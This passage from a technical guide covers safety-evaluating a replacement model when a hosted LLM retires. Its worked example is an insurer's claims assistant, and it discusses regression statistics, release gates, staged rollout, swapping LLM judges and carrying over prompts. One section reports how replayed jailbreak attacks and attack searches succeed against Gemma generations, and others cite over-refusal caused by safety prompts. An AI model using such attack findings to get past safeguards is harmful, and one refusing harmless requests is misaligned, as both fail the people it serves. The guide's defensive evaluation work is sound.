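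Across three upgrades and three subjects, the total score rose in six of the nine comparisons. In each of those six, however, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the mathematics score rose by 7.3 points, but performance fell on 6% of the problems.

Xu and Wu also checked what a deployer would have seen after asking each question once. Across the nine comparisons there were 175 negative flips, of which only 87, about half, were reliable regressions. Another 115 reliable regressions, more than half of the total, did not show up as negative flips.

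These rates probably overstate what the insurer would find. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and none of the questions concerned safety. Their 20-point threshold would also be far too lenient for a safety test. If refusals of a fraudulent request fell from 98% to 90%, their method would typically class the two models as "practically equivalent" on that request.

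Whether a test shows a regression can depend on how strictly it checks formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions when the checker required the exact format, but only 0.04 points lower when it ignored superficial differences. The insurer needs the strict check for payment orders, which its server has to read, but can use the lenient one for letters to customers.

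Knowing in advance which prompts will give a different result on the replacement model would save a lot of work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined easily computed indicators, such as a model's confidence or how far the two versions' outputs diverge. None worked universally, so the insurer has to run the prompts.

### Old attacks on a new model

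Many deployers keep a collection of attacks that once worked and replay them on each new model. This takes little effort, but it can make a vulnerable model look safe. Mitra replayed the attacks developed for each Gemma generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded.

If a deployer moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and re-ran its old attacks, the new model would look about three times as safe. Attacks developed for Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, while attacks developed for other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. But attacks developed for Gemma 3 succeeded on it 33.7% of the time.

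The collection is biased because the search kept attacks that worked on the old model, and a different model tends to fail in different places. The undisguised requests had no such bias, and they did show that Gemma 3 was the weakest generation, though they showed a third of the success rate. A fixed test set can therefore help compare models if nobody chose its prompts for their effect on one of them.

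The insurer's 1,000 prompts may have the opposite bias. If the team kept adjusting its system prompt until the old model passed, the old model's score is inflated and the comparison is biased against the new model. The insurer should still replay its old attacks, because any that work on the new model are vulnerabilities that attackers may already know about. But a low success rate for these old attacks is not evidence that the new model resists attack.

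### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Suppose the old and new models each fail 20 of the insurer's 1,000 prompts. They have five failures in common. The new model's other 15 failures are negative flips (prompts the old model passed), and it passes 15 prompts that the old model failed. The insurer had sorted its prompts by risk before the test.

| Risk category | Prompts | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Negative flips | Prompts newly passed |
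|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving fraudulent claims | 300 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Revealing medical details | 200 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Refusing valid claims | 500 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The totals are equal because the new model is better at paying valid claims and worse at everything that could cause serious harm.

Only the 30 prompts on which the models disagree, called *discordant* items, show which model is safer. If the models were equally safe, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The overall split of 15 to 15 gives no sign of a difference. In the two categories that involve serious harm, however, the new model did worse on 11 of 13 discordant prompts, and a fair coin would give a split at least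 that uneven only about 2% of the time. This calculation is valid only if the insurer decided to group those categories before it saw the results.

To approve a successor, the insurer needs the stricter comparison that Lee and colleagues use, in which the new model has to show that any decline is acceptably small. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*, and its margin is the largest rise in the failure rate that the insurer would accept. If b is the number of negative flips, c the number of newly passed prompts and n the number of prompts, the estimated rise d and its standard error are

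d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The new model passes if d + 1.645 × SE is below the margin, which gives 95% confidence that the true rise is also below it. Here d is zero and the standard error is 0.55 percentage points, so the upper limit is 0.9 points. The model would pass with a one-point margin but fail with a half-point margin. If the insurer ignored the pairing and compared two separate failure rates of 2%, the limit would be 1.03 points and the model would fail the one-point margin too.

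A thousand prompts are too few for a strict margin. If the old and new models are equally safe but disagree on 3% of prompts, the new one has only a 57% chance of passing a test of this size with a one-point margin. To raise that chance to 80%, the insurer needs about 1,850 prompts, or 7,400 for a half-point margin.

None of this helps with the medical details category, where the new model has four new failures in 200 prompts. While the insurer still has access to the old model, it should first repeat those four prompts many times on both models to check whether the failures were due to chance. It should then repeat the rest of the category, because single runs can also miss regressions.

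For a failure that should never happen, the useful calculation is how high the true rate could be when the test finds none. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. One failure would raise it to about 0.16%. If the insurer had only its 200 medical prompts and the model passed them all, the limit would be 1.5%.

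The trials have to be independent, because repeating one prompt 3,000 times tests only one situation. Claude Opus 4.7 did not misbehave in any of its 80 runs on ODCV-Bench, but the runs came in pairs from 40 scenarios, so Li and colleagues counted them as 40 trials. Using a slightly stricter confidence level, they calculated an upper limit of 8.81% on the misbehaviour rate. A perfect result on the benchmark is therefore compatible with misbehaviour in about one in eleven similar scenarios.

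Even a 0.1% leak rate may be too high. If the assistant handled 10,000 conversations a day as difficult as the test prompts, it could leak medical details ten times a day. Ordinary customers are less hostile than red teamers, so the real rate would probably be much lower, but the test can't show by how much. Restricting the records that the server gives the assistant would be an easier way to protect medical details than running tens of thousands of extra trials.

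### Conditions for release

A *compatibility gate* blocks a new model until it meets conditions the deployer wrote down beforehand. Chishti and colleagues call those conditions a production contract. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that the deployer should set a hard limit for each kind of severe failure, so that no gain in usefulness can make up for exceeding it. They also recommend testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. They report no experiments, but the insurer's results show why separate limits are useful, because a gate that checked only the total would have let the new model through.

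The insurer's gate might look like this:

| Risk category | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Revealing medical details | No failures in 3,000 varied trials |
| Approving fraudulent claims | Rise in failures below one point with 95% confidence, on about 1,850 prompts |
| Refusing valid claims | Rise in failures below two points with 95% confidence |
| Payment orders | The server can read every order in the test |
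| New attacks | No higher success rate than on the old model, and a fix for every severe success |

Chishti and colleagues ran their 25-prompt trial of Claude models by hand on the chat website. Database and authentication code stayed mostly stable between models, but structured data did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change would break a program that expected the old format, so the trial shows that testing by category can catch practical problems.

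The study is too small to show much more. The website offers no fixed model versions, and some comparisons were between cheaper and more expensive models rather than between generations. Chishti and colleagues concede that they chose their thresholds by intuition. They ran each prompt at most five times, and a model that passes all five runs could still have a true pass rate of only 55%. To confirm the 95% pass rate in their database example, a deployer would need 59 passes in a row. Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs are enough and how to tell whether a set of prompts covers the risks that matter. No published study has yet tested whether such gates prevent harm in real products.

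Searches for new attacks also need to be repeated. In Mitra's searches on Gemma 2, the success rate ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% between runs that differed only in their random starting point. After a single run on each model, the insurer could easily pick the wrong one as safer. Each search tried about 10,000 attacks in roughly four hours, so running several is practical, at least on a deployer's own machines. The insurer should run several searches against both models, with equal effort, before the old one is retired.

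The insurer should test the whole assistant, including its filters, tools and document search, because a fault in one part does not always reach the customer. *RAGFlip* (2026) measured this for upgrades to document search. When a new search component missed relevant passages that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases, mostly because the model was already getting the other questions wrong before the upgrade. Testing the search component alone would have exaggerated the damage, and it could also miss a fault that arises only when the parts work together.

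### Shadow running and staged traffic

Test prompts are guesses at what customers will ask. In *shadow running*, the deployer sends a copy of each real request to the new model but gives customers only the old model's answers. The new model's payment orders go to a dummy server that moves no money.

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure for this stage. The deployer sorts each response by outcome, such as pay, refuse or refer to staff, and counts how often the two versions' outcomes differ. If they differed on 3% of 10,000 daily requests, the insurer would have 300 disagreements a day. Staff could start with those in which only the new model's outcome was to pay. Abbas and colleagues point out that the measure cannot detect a change within an outcome. If both models pay but the new one pays twice as much, the count stays the same, so the insurer should compare the amounts separately.

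In longer conversations, shadow running can't test how the new model handles customers' replies to its answers, because customers reply only to the old model. It also doubles the number of models that process customers' medical details, which the insurer may need to clear with its privacy officer.

The next stage is to let the new model serve a small share of customers and increase that share in steps. Small steps limit the harm, but they also limit what the insurer can learn. With 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, the new model would handle 100 a day. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would take 30 days to have a 95% chance of appearing even once. The insurer has set aside 14 days for this stage, which it could divide as follows:

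| Share of customers | Days | Conversations | Expected number of 1-in-1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 4 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 35,000 | 35 |

The first step would catch only an obvious fault, such as unreadable payment orders. Rarer failures would probably appear in the second step, but somebody would have to notice them. The insurer should decide in advance which failures would stop the rollout, because stopping becomes harder once half of its customers depend on the new model.

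### When there is no way back

In ordinary software, teams respond to a bad release by restoring the previous version. A deployer of a hosted model can do that only until the old model retires. If the insurer moves its last customers on the retirement date and discovers a serious fault the next morning, it can't switch them back. It should finish the rollout at least a week or two before that date, even if that means starting with fewer tests complete on the less serious risks.

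After that, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the old model. It could switch to another model, continue with an assistant that answers questions but cannot order payments, or hand all claims to its staff. Chishti and colleagues include switching to a fallback among their responses to a failed gate, and Abbas and colleagues want the same evaluation report to cover both the fallback's behaviour and the quality of the system's answers. That seems right, since customers would be using the fallback when something had already gone wrong.

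A fallback model has to pass the same safety evaluations as the first model, and pass them again whenever it changes. It also has its own retirement date. OpenAI has decided to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the same day in January 2027, so a deployer using one as the fallback for the other will lose both at once. A model from another provider avoids this and would also help in an outage, but the insurer would have to adapt its system prompt and keep a second set of test results up to date.

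The assistant that can't make payments takes less work to maintain, because most of the possible financial harm comes from the payment tool. It still needs the tests for medical details.

The insurer should also test the switch itself by making the main model unavailable. Kim's study of retirements found applications that caught the error and carried on with an empty or invented answer, and a faulty switch could do the same. The insurer should run a similar trial of handing claims to staff. If the assistant normally settles 2,000 claims a day and the staff can manage 500, the backlog will grow by 1,500 claims each day the assistant is off.

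## Replacing the model that grades the evaluations

When one judge graded both of the insurer's models, each model failed 20 of the 1,000 prompts. Suppose the judge had been retired in the same month, and its replacement had counted 35 failures for the new assistant. The insurer would not have known whether the assistant was less safe or the new judge was stricter.

Keeping the old assistant's answers makes it possible to distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in the judge. If the new judge also finds about 35 failures in the old answers, the assistant has probably not got worse. This works even after the old assistant has been retired, since the judge needs only the saved text. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn that retiring a judge can make earlier results impossible to reproduce, and they recommend revalidating judges continually.

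Public benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI built HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, to use GPT-4.1 as the grader, and GPT-4.1 is one of the models it will retire in January. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B as the grader instead. With that grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions than OpenAI had reported for the same model.

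### Severity, ranking and resolution

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new judge can differ from the old one. It can be stricter or more lenient throughout, it can rank answers differently, or it can stop telling them apart. Suppose the insurer's judge scores five letters for safety from 1 to 10, and a letter passes with 6 or more.

| Letter | Old judge | Stricter judge | Judge with a different ranking | Judge that has lost resolution |
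|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Passed | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, D | All |

The insurer can correct for the stricter judge by lowering the pass mark to 5. No pass mark can correct for the judge that ranks the letters differently. It passes letter D and fails letter C, and the average score doesn't reveal the problem because it hasn't changed. The judge that gives every letter a 6 is useless because it passes even letter E.

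### What happened when researchers changed versions

Zhang and Yang collected 348 machine learning research proposals whose flaws human reviewers had already identified. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the proposals, and kept the weights fixed so that no provider could interfere.

Newer judges were sometimes stricter than their predecessors and sometimes more lenient. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but it was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. In a further test of hosted models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations.

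Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a research team had used it instead of version 3.1 to pick the best 30%, 59% of the selection would have changed. The 59% overstates the effect of the upgrade, because version 3.1 changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the proposals a second time. Zhang and Yang attribute only about 14 percentage points of the change to the new version. The selection also depends on how the program breaks the many ties, so the 93% is the clearer sign of failure.

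Someone reading a few of Mistral's gradings would probably not have noticed that its scores had collapsed, because it still wrote specific comments on each proposal and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and the scores did not collapse when the same model reviewed computer code. Deployers therefore have to check a judge with their own prompt and on their own kind of text.

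Such differences may arise because the newer version knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma in randomised trials, giving both versions either the same facts about a proposal or irrelevant facts in the same format. The relevant facts barely narrowed the gap between versions, and the irrelevant ones narrowed it at least as much. Adding background information to the judge's prompt is therefore unlikely to restore the old scores.

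In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a 1,000-point scale. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Upgrade | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

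The largest shift was 13% of the scale. All the models ran on Amazon's cloud, so changes in serving software may account for part of these differences. Sunkavalli calculates that having both versions re-mark the same 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift would require about 100 essays.

Judges are usually chosen by how well their marks correlate with human marks, but this would not have shown how strict each judge was. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, while their average marks differed by up to 219 points.

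### How far this applies to safety grading

Essays and proposals are graded by degrees, but a safety judge usually gives a yes-or-no verdict. Most answers pass, so small errors matter a great deal. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 1,000 answers are unsafe. A judge that catches 95% of them but also flags 1.6% of the safe answers will report 19 real failures and about 16 false ones, 35 in total.

No published study seems to have upgraded a general-purpose safety judge by one version and checked both versions against human verdicts. The closest is *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which re-graded stored answers to attacks after replacing the judge, GPT-5 nano, with the larger GPT-5 mini. For one attack on GPT-4o mini, the success rate under the old judge was 68% in one test condition and 4% in another. Under the new judge, both rates fell, to 54% and 1%, but the gap between the conditions remained large.

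Broad rankings can also stay much the same when the judge changes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) re-graded seven models' HealthBench answers with a judge from a different developer. Scores fell by 0.7 to 5.1 points, but the order of the models stayed similar.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same 3,534 clinical answers and agreed on 67% of them. GPT-5.4 nano rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. The measured benefit of a safety prompt was 24.7 points with one judge and 13.1 with the other.

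The gap between these judges' unsafe rates also depended on which model had written the answers. It was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but less than 5 for Grok 4.3. If the insurer were choosing between two such models, changing the judge could reverse which one looked safer. Re-grading only the old assistant's answers may therefore not show how the new judge would grade the new assistant's.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 prompts that all defined harm in the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Verdicts on copyright requests were by far the most sensitive to wording, with a swing of 39.6 percentage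 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological harms. Judges may therefore be more consistent on clear-cut dangers. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare against, so the study cannot show which wording was right.

Hosted toxicity classifiers raised the same problem before language-model judges became common. Google could retrain its Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, without changing its address, so scores from different years might not be comparable. Downloadable safety classifiers also differ between generations. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran three generations of Meta's Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts asking for misinformation. The first two typically flagged under 10%, while the third often flagged 30 to 50%, depending on the language. The next generation, Llama Guard 4, scored slightly below Llama Guard 3 on the labelled test sets in *Safety Reconstructed*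 (2026).

An old and a new judge can agree and both be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified gradings of answers to adversarial attacks, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. To tell whether a judge has changed for the worse, a deployer needs some answers that people have graded.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

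A hosted judge can also change without notice while it is grading live conversations. The tests for silent updates may reveal this, but they don't show whether the judge caused a fall in the product's scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to determine this using an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-graded answers.

1. Before monitoring starts, people mark the anchors, and the deployer records how far the judge's marks differ from theirs on average.
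2. While the judge grades live answers, it also re-grades a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth answer.
3. A program keeps a running total of the evidence that the judge's marks have moved away from the human ones.
4. A separate program does the same for a fall in the product's scores.
5. If only the product's alarm goes off, the deployer blames the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the product's alarm, it blames the judge.

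The method works because the anchors never change. A worse assistant cannot affect the marks on them, so if those marks shift, the judge must have changed.

The evidence in step 3 works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with €1 and, before each re-grading, bets that the judge has become stricter. With all marks scaled from 0 to 1, the gap on an anchor is

g = (judge's mark − human mark + 1) / 2

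and the bet multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(q₀ − g)

where q₀ is the average gap at the start and λ is the stake, which the program must choose before it sees the new mark. Suppose q₀ is 0.5, meaning that the judge originally agreed with people on average, and λ is 0.5. If the judge gives 0.4 to an answer that people marked 0.8, then g is 0.3 and the money grows by 10%. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient.

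If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair. A gambler who makes fair bets with €1, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If two gamblers bet this way and the alarm sounds when either reaches €20, the chance of ever falsely blaming the judge is at most 10%. This limit is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often somebody looks. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every re-grading, lacks this protection, and in Li's experiments it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the method may still miss a real change.

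Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through simulated streams of 1,200 answers. With 200 anchors and a re-grading after every fifth answer, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers later. With 50 anchors and a re-grading after every twentieth answer, it detected the change in only four.

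The new judge in that test was more lenient, so it could not have lowered the product's scores. Li therefore also gave the original judge stricter instructions, which did lower them. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in every run when Li repeated the experiment on text summaries.

In half of those runs the product had really got worse as well, and "judge" still counted as the correct verdict, so an insurer that got this verdict could not assume its assistant was fine. It would have to recheck the judge against human marks and then grade the recent answers again. The method is also weaker at detecting a change that affects only one topic, such as a change in how the judge treats medical details.

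### Handing over to a new judge

For a planned replacement, the insurer doesn't need sequential monitoring, because it can have both judges grade the same answers before the old one retires. It could proceed as follows:

1. Save the assistant's full answers, the grading prompt, the judge's version and its raw verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's version of HealthBench, which *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used, separates producing answers from grading them, so a new judge can grade old answers.
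2. Build an anchor set with enough failures in it. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about four unsafe ones, so the insurer should deliberately choose perhaps 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers, from every risk category and from both assistants. If the new judge catches all 100 unsafe ones, its miss rate on similar answers is below about 3% with 95% confidence.
3. Have people grade the anchors before they see any judge's verdict. Dietz and colleagues point out that reviewers tend to go along with a model's label, even when it is wrong.
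4. Run both judges several times on the anchors and the stored answers. The repeats show how much each judge disagrees with itself.
5. Compare the results before changing the assistant.

The new judge may be unable to grade the most important answers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tried GPT-5.5 as a HealthBench judge, but OpenAI's input filter rejected every request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that one of its own grading scripts counted failed judge calls as safe. If a filter blocked the worst answers, a script with this fault would count them as safe. The insurer should count failed gradings separately and have people grade those answers.

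Zhang and Yang suggest how to act on the comparison of numerical scores. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, the deployer should not use it. If the ranking has changed by more than either judge's own variation, the deployer should re-grade the old answers with the new judge. If only the severity has changed, the deployer can convert the scores. They found that about 24 well-chosen anchors are enough for a judge that still works, but borderline results need more. For 12.5% of 48 anchors and 33% of 220 other proposals, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about whether the proposal met the pass mark.

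Converting scores from one judge's scale to another is called *equating*. The simplest method adds a constant. *Linear equating* also adjusts the spread:

converted mark = mₕ + (sₕ / sⱼ)(x − mⱼ)

Here x is the judge's mark, m and s are the average and standard deviation on the anchors, and the subscripts h and j stand for the human markers and the judge. Using human marks as the target avoids copying the old judge's errors. With 100 anchor essays, Sunkavalli found that a constant correction reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and linear equating reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched percentiles reduced it only to 178.

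Equating is good enough for following an average over time, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is safe. Even after its scores were corrected by a constant, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges, put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Re-grading avoids the conversion and costs little: the insurer could grade 1,000 stored answers five times for $8 at the price Li paid for a strong judge, about $0.0016 per grading.

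The insurer could avoid most forced replacements by using an open-weight judge, but would still have to check it against human verdicts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 marked 45% of empty answers as unsafe, along with refusals that merely named the dangerous subject. Such a judge might penalise the assistant for refusing the insurer's fraud prompts. If an open-weight judge passes the check but is weaker than the hosted one, the insurer could use the hosted judge for release decisions and the open-weight one to compare successive assistants on a fixed scale.

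## Carrying prompts and fine-tunes over to a new model

The insurer can connect its assistant to a new model by editing one name in its code, but it wrote its system prompt and trained its fine-tune for the old model. The fine-tune will not run on the new model, and the prompt will run but may have a different effect.

### Prompts written for another model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure how much performance a deployer loses by keeping its old prompt. If A is the system's score on a task, then

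transfer gap = A(new model, old model's best prompt) − A(new model, its own best prompt)

On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, GPT-4o scored 91.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.3% with the same prompt. With a prompt optimised for o3, it scored 98.4%, which is 6.1 points higher. A deployer that saw only the first two scores would have thought the prompt had transferred well.

PromptBridge is designed to close this gap automatically. It first searches for the best prompts for the old and new models on some practice tasks. GPT-5 then describes how the two sets of prompts differ and uses that description to rewrite other prompts for the new model. The rewritten prompts raised o3's HumanEval score to 97.2%. The method worked less reliably in a system of four cooperating agents. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the planning agent, the system scored 92.1% with the old prompt and 87.2%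 with the rewritten one.

Other automatic optimisers sometimes made performance much worse. GEPA, for example, produced a prompt that cut Llama's HumanEval score from 68.7% to 36.0%. All these tools optimise for task scores, so they could delete a safety instruction without any visible drop in those scores. The insurer should rerun its safety tests on any prompt that a program has rewritten.

### Two companies' migrations

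Tursio sells a search tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5 preview. GPT-4.1 often left out steps that the older model had inferred, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about "the last three months". OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4.1 guide that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred".

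Safety instructions can depend on the same kind of inference. If the insurer's prompt says to be careful with suspicious claims, one model may refer them to staff, while a more literal model may add a warning and pay them.

Tursio's developers replaced short prompts with explicit rules and examples, in some cases expanding a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Since they had revised the prompts in response to those tests, the result shows only that they fixed the known failures. They also built a separate set of 110 questions from real customer use, including reworded versions of questions that had failed. Their first migration took a couple of months, and they say this process reduces that to a couple of weeks.

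Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They followed six steps:

1. List the models that pass the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability.
2. Drop any that cannot reliably produce the required output format.
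3. Count how often each model answers "I don't know", and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop any that are slower, less correct or much more likely to say "I don't know".
5. Check the style of the answers, adjust the prompt if necessary and test again.
6. Choose a set of models that covers every region and type of file.

Two OpenAI open-weight models failed at step two. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of the correct format to its prompt, and it became the main replacement. It answered correctly more often than Haiku, by an estimated 9.8 percentage points on the company's own questions and 6.4 on a public test. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took over requests that involve files.

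The team then tried five rewrites of the old prompt for Nova 2 Lite, some by hand and some with automatic tools. None was clearly better on both test sets. Amazon's own tool lowered correctness on the public test by about 3 points.

Casey and colleagues compared an automatic grader with human gradings and used its error rates to correct the results. Their formula assumes that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone grades it, so the insurer should not use it unchanged for safety tests. The judge described earlier reported 35 failures among 1,000 answers when only 20 were unsafe. The formula would estimate about 80 unsafe answers from that judge's verdicts and error rates. The insurer would need to start from a realistic failure rate, such as 2%.

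Other studies also disagree about how well prompts transfer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt optimised for one model improved another's average accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings and reduced it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4%. The findings of *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* partly explain the disagreement. Instructions about meaning transfer reliably, but output formats and provider-specific formatting need adapting. That fits Verint's experience. The insurer can reasonably start with its old prompt, fix the format of payment orders first, and rewrite other instructions only where tests show a problem.

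### Safety instructions

None of the prompt studies above measured safety. A safety instruction can fail by not stopping harmful answers or by making the model refuse harmless requests.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested three models on requests whose harm becomes apparent only when the model combines several pieces of information. A system prompt telling the models to consider this combined harm made all three safer. But on 100 sensitive but harmless questions, it raised refusals from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2. A deployer that moved this prompt from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5.2 would get little warning of that increase from GPT-5.2's low refusal rate without the prompt.

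Some models barely respond to safety instructions in a prompt. *MinorBench* (2025) tested whether six models refuse questions unsuitable for children. Explicit child-safety rules sharply increased refusals in nearly all of them, but R1 Distilled, a reasoning model, refused no more than 30% of the questions. For models that handle images, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that safety prompts brought limited and inconsistent gains, while refusals of harmless requests rose to as much as 43.7% in one test.

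Stronger wording may not help. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) argues that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses, and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the new model confuses fraudulent claims with unusual but honest ones, a stricter prompt will make it reject more of both. The insurer therefore needs to rerun both its 500 valid-claim prompts and its fraud prompts after every change to a safety instruction.

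An agent's saved memory or instructions can also work differently after a move to a new model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested the same saved state in three models. Compliance under pressure differed by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek. The saved state affected Gemma most and GLM hardly at all.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

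A fine-tune on OpenAI's platform stops working when its base model retires, and customers are also losing the ability to train a new one. OpenAI announced a closure in three stages:

| Date | Who loses the ability to start fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model on the platform |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
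| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will keep running until those models shut down on 14 January 2027.

If the insurer's fine-tune runs on GPT-4.1, the insurer has eight days under OpenAI's schedule when it can use the fine-tune but not retrain it. If staff discover during that time that the fine-tune approves a certain kind of fraud, they can change the system prompt, add a check on the server or switch to another model, but they cannot retrain the fine-tune on corrected data.

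After 14 January the insurer could use OpenAI's recommended replacement, `gpt-6-luna`, without a fine-tune and put sample claim letters in its prompt. It could also fine-tune a model on another provider's platform, or download an open-weight model and train that. If OpenAI's platform offers a base model with a later retirement date, one last fine-tune on that model would delay the switch. Each option produces a system the insurer has never tested.

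### What retraining requires

The insurer supplied the training data but never received the fine-tuned weights. To build an equivalent, it needs to have kept:

- the training examples and their correct answers, with a record of which ones it set aside for validation;
- the code that cleaned and formatted the examples, and the system prompt used with them;
- the name of the base snapshot and the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data;
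- acceptance tests with pass marks, using prompts that were never in the training data;
- the old fine-tune's answers to those tests and to a sample of ordinary requests.

An organization should keep its own copy of every prompt. OpenAI closed its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

The old training settings are only a starting point for the new model. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied small models that run on phones and learn from each user's past choices. When they retrained on two newer models, the best number of passes through the data was eight for one and two for the other. Even with identical settings, two training runs differed in accuracy by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. The insurer's acceptance tests therefore apply to one particular training run, and the insurer should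 release the exact model it tested.

Chen and colleagues point out that storing users' labelled histories for future retraining conflicts with the principle of holding as little personal data as possible. Claim letters contain medical details, so the insurer needs a legal basis for keeping them, or must remove those details first.

### Adding an old fine-tune to new weights

If a deployer has the weights, it may be able to reuse a fine-tune without training again. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtract the old base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. They add the result, called a *difference vector*, to the new base model:

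Δ = (old fine-tuned weights) − (old base weights)

new fine-tuned weights ≈ (new base weights) + Δ

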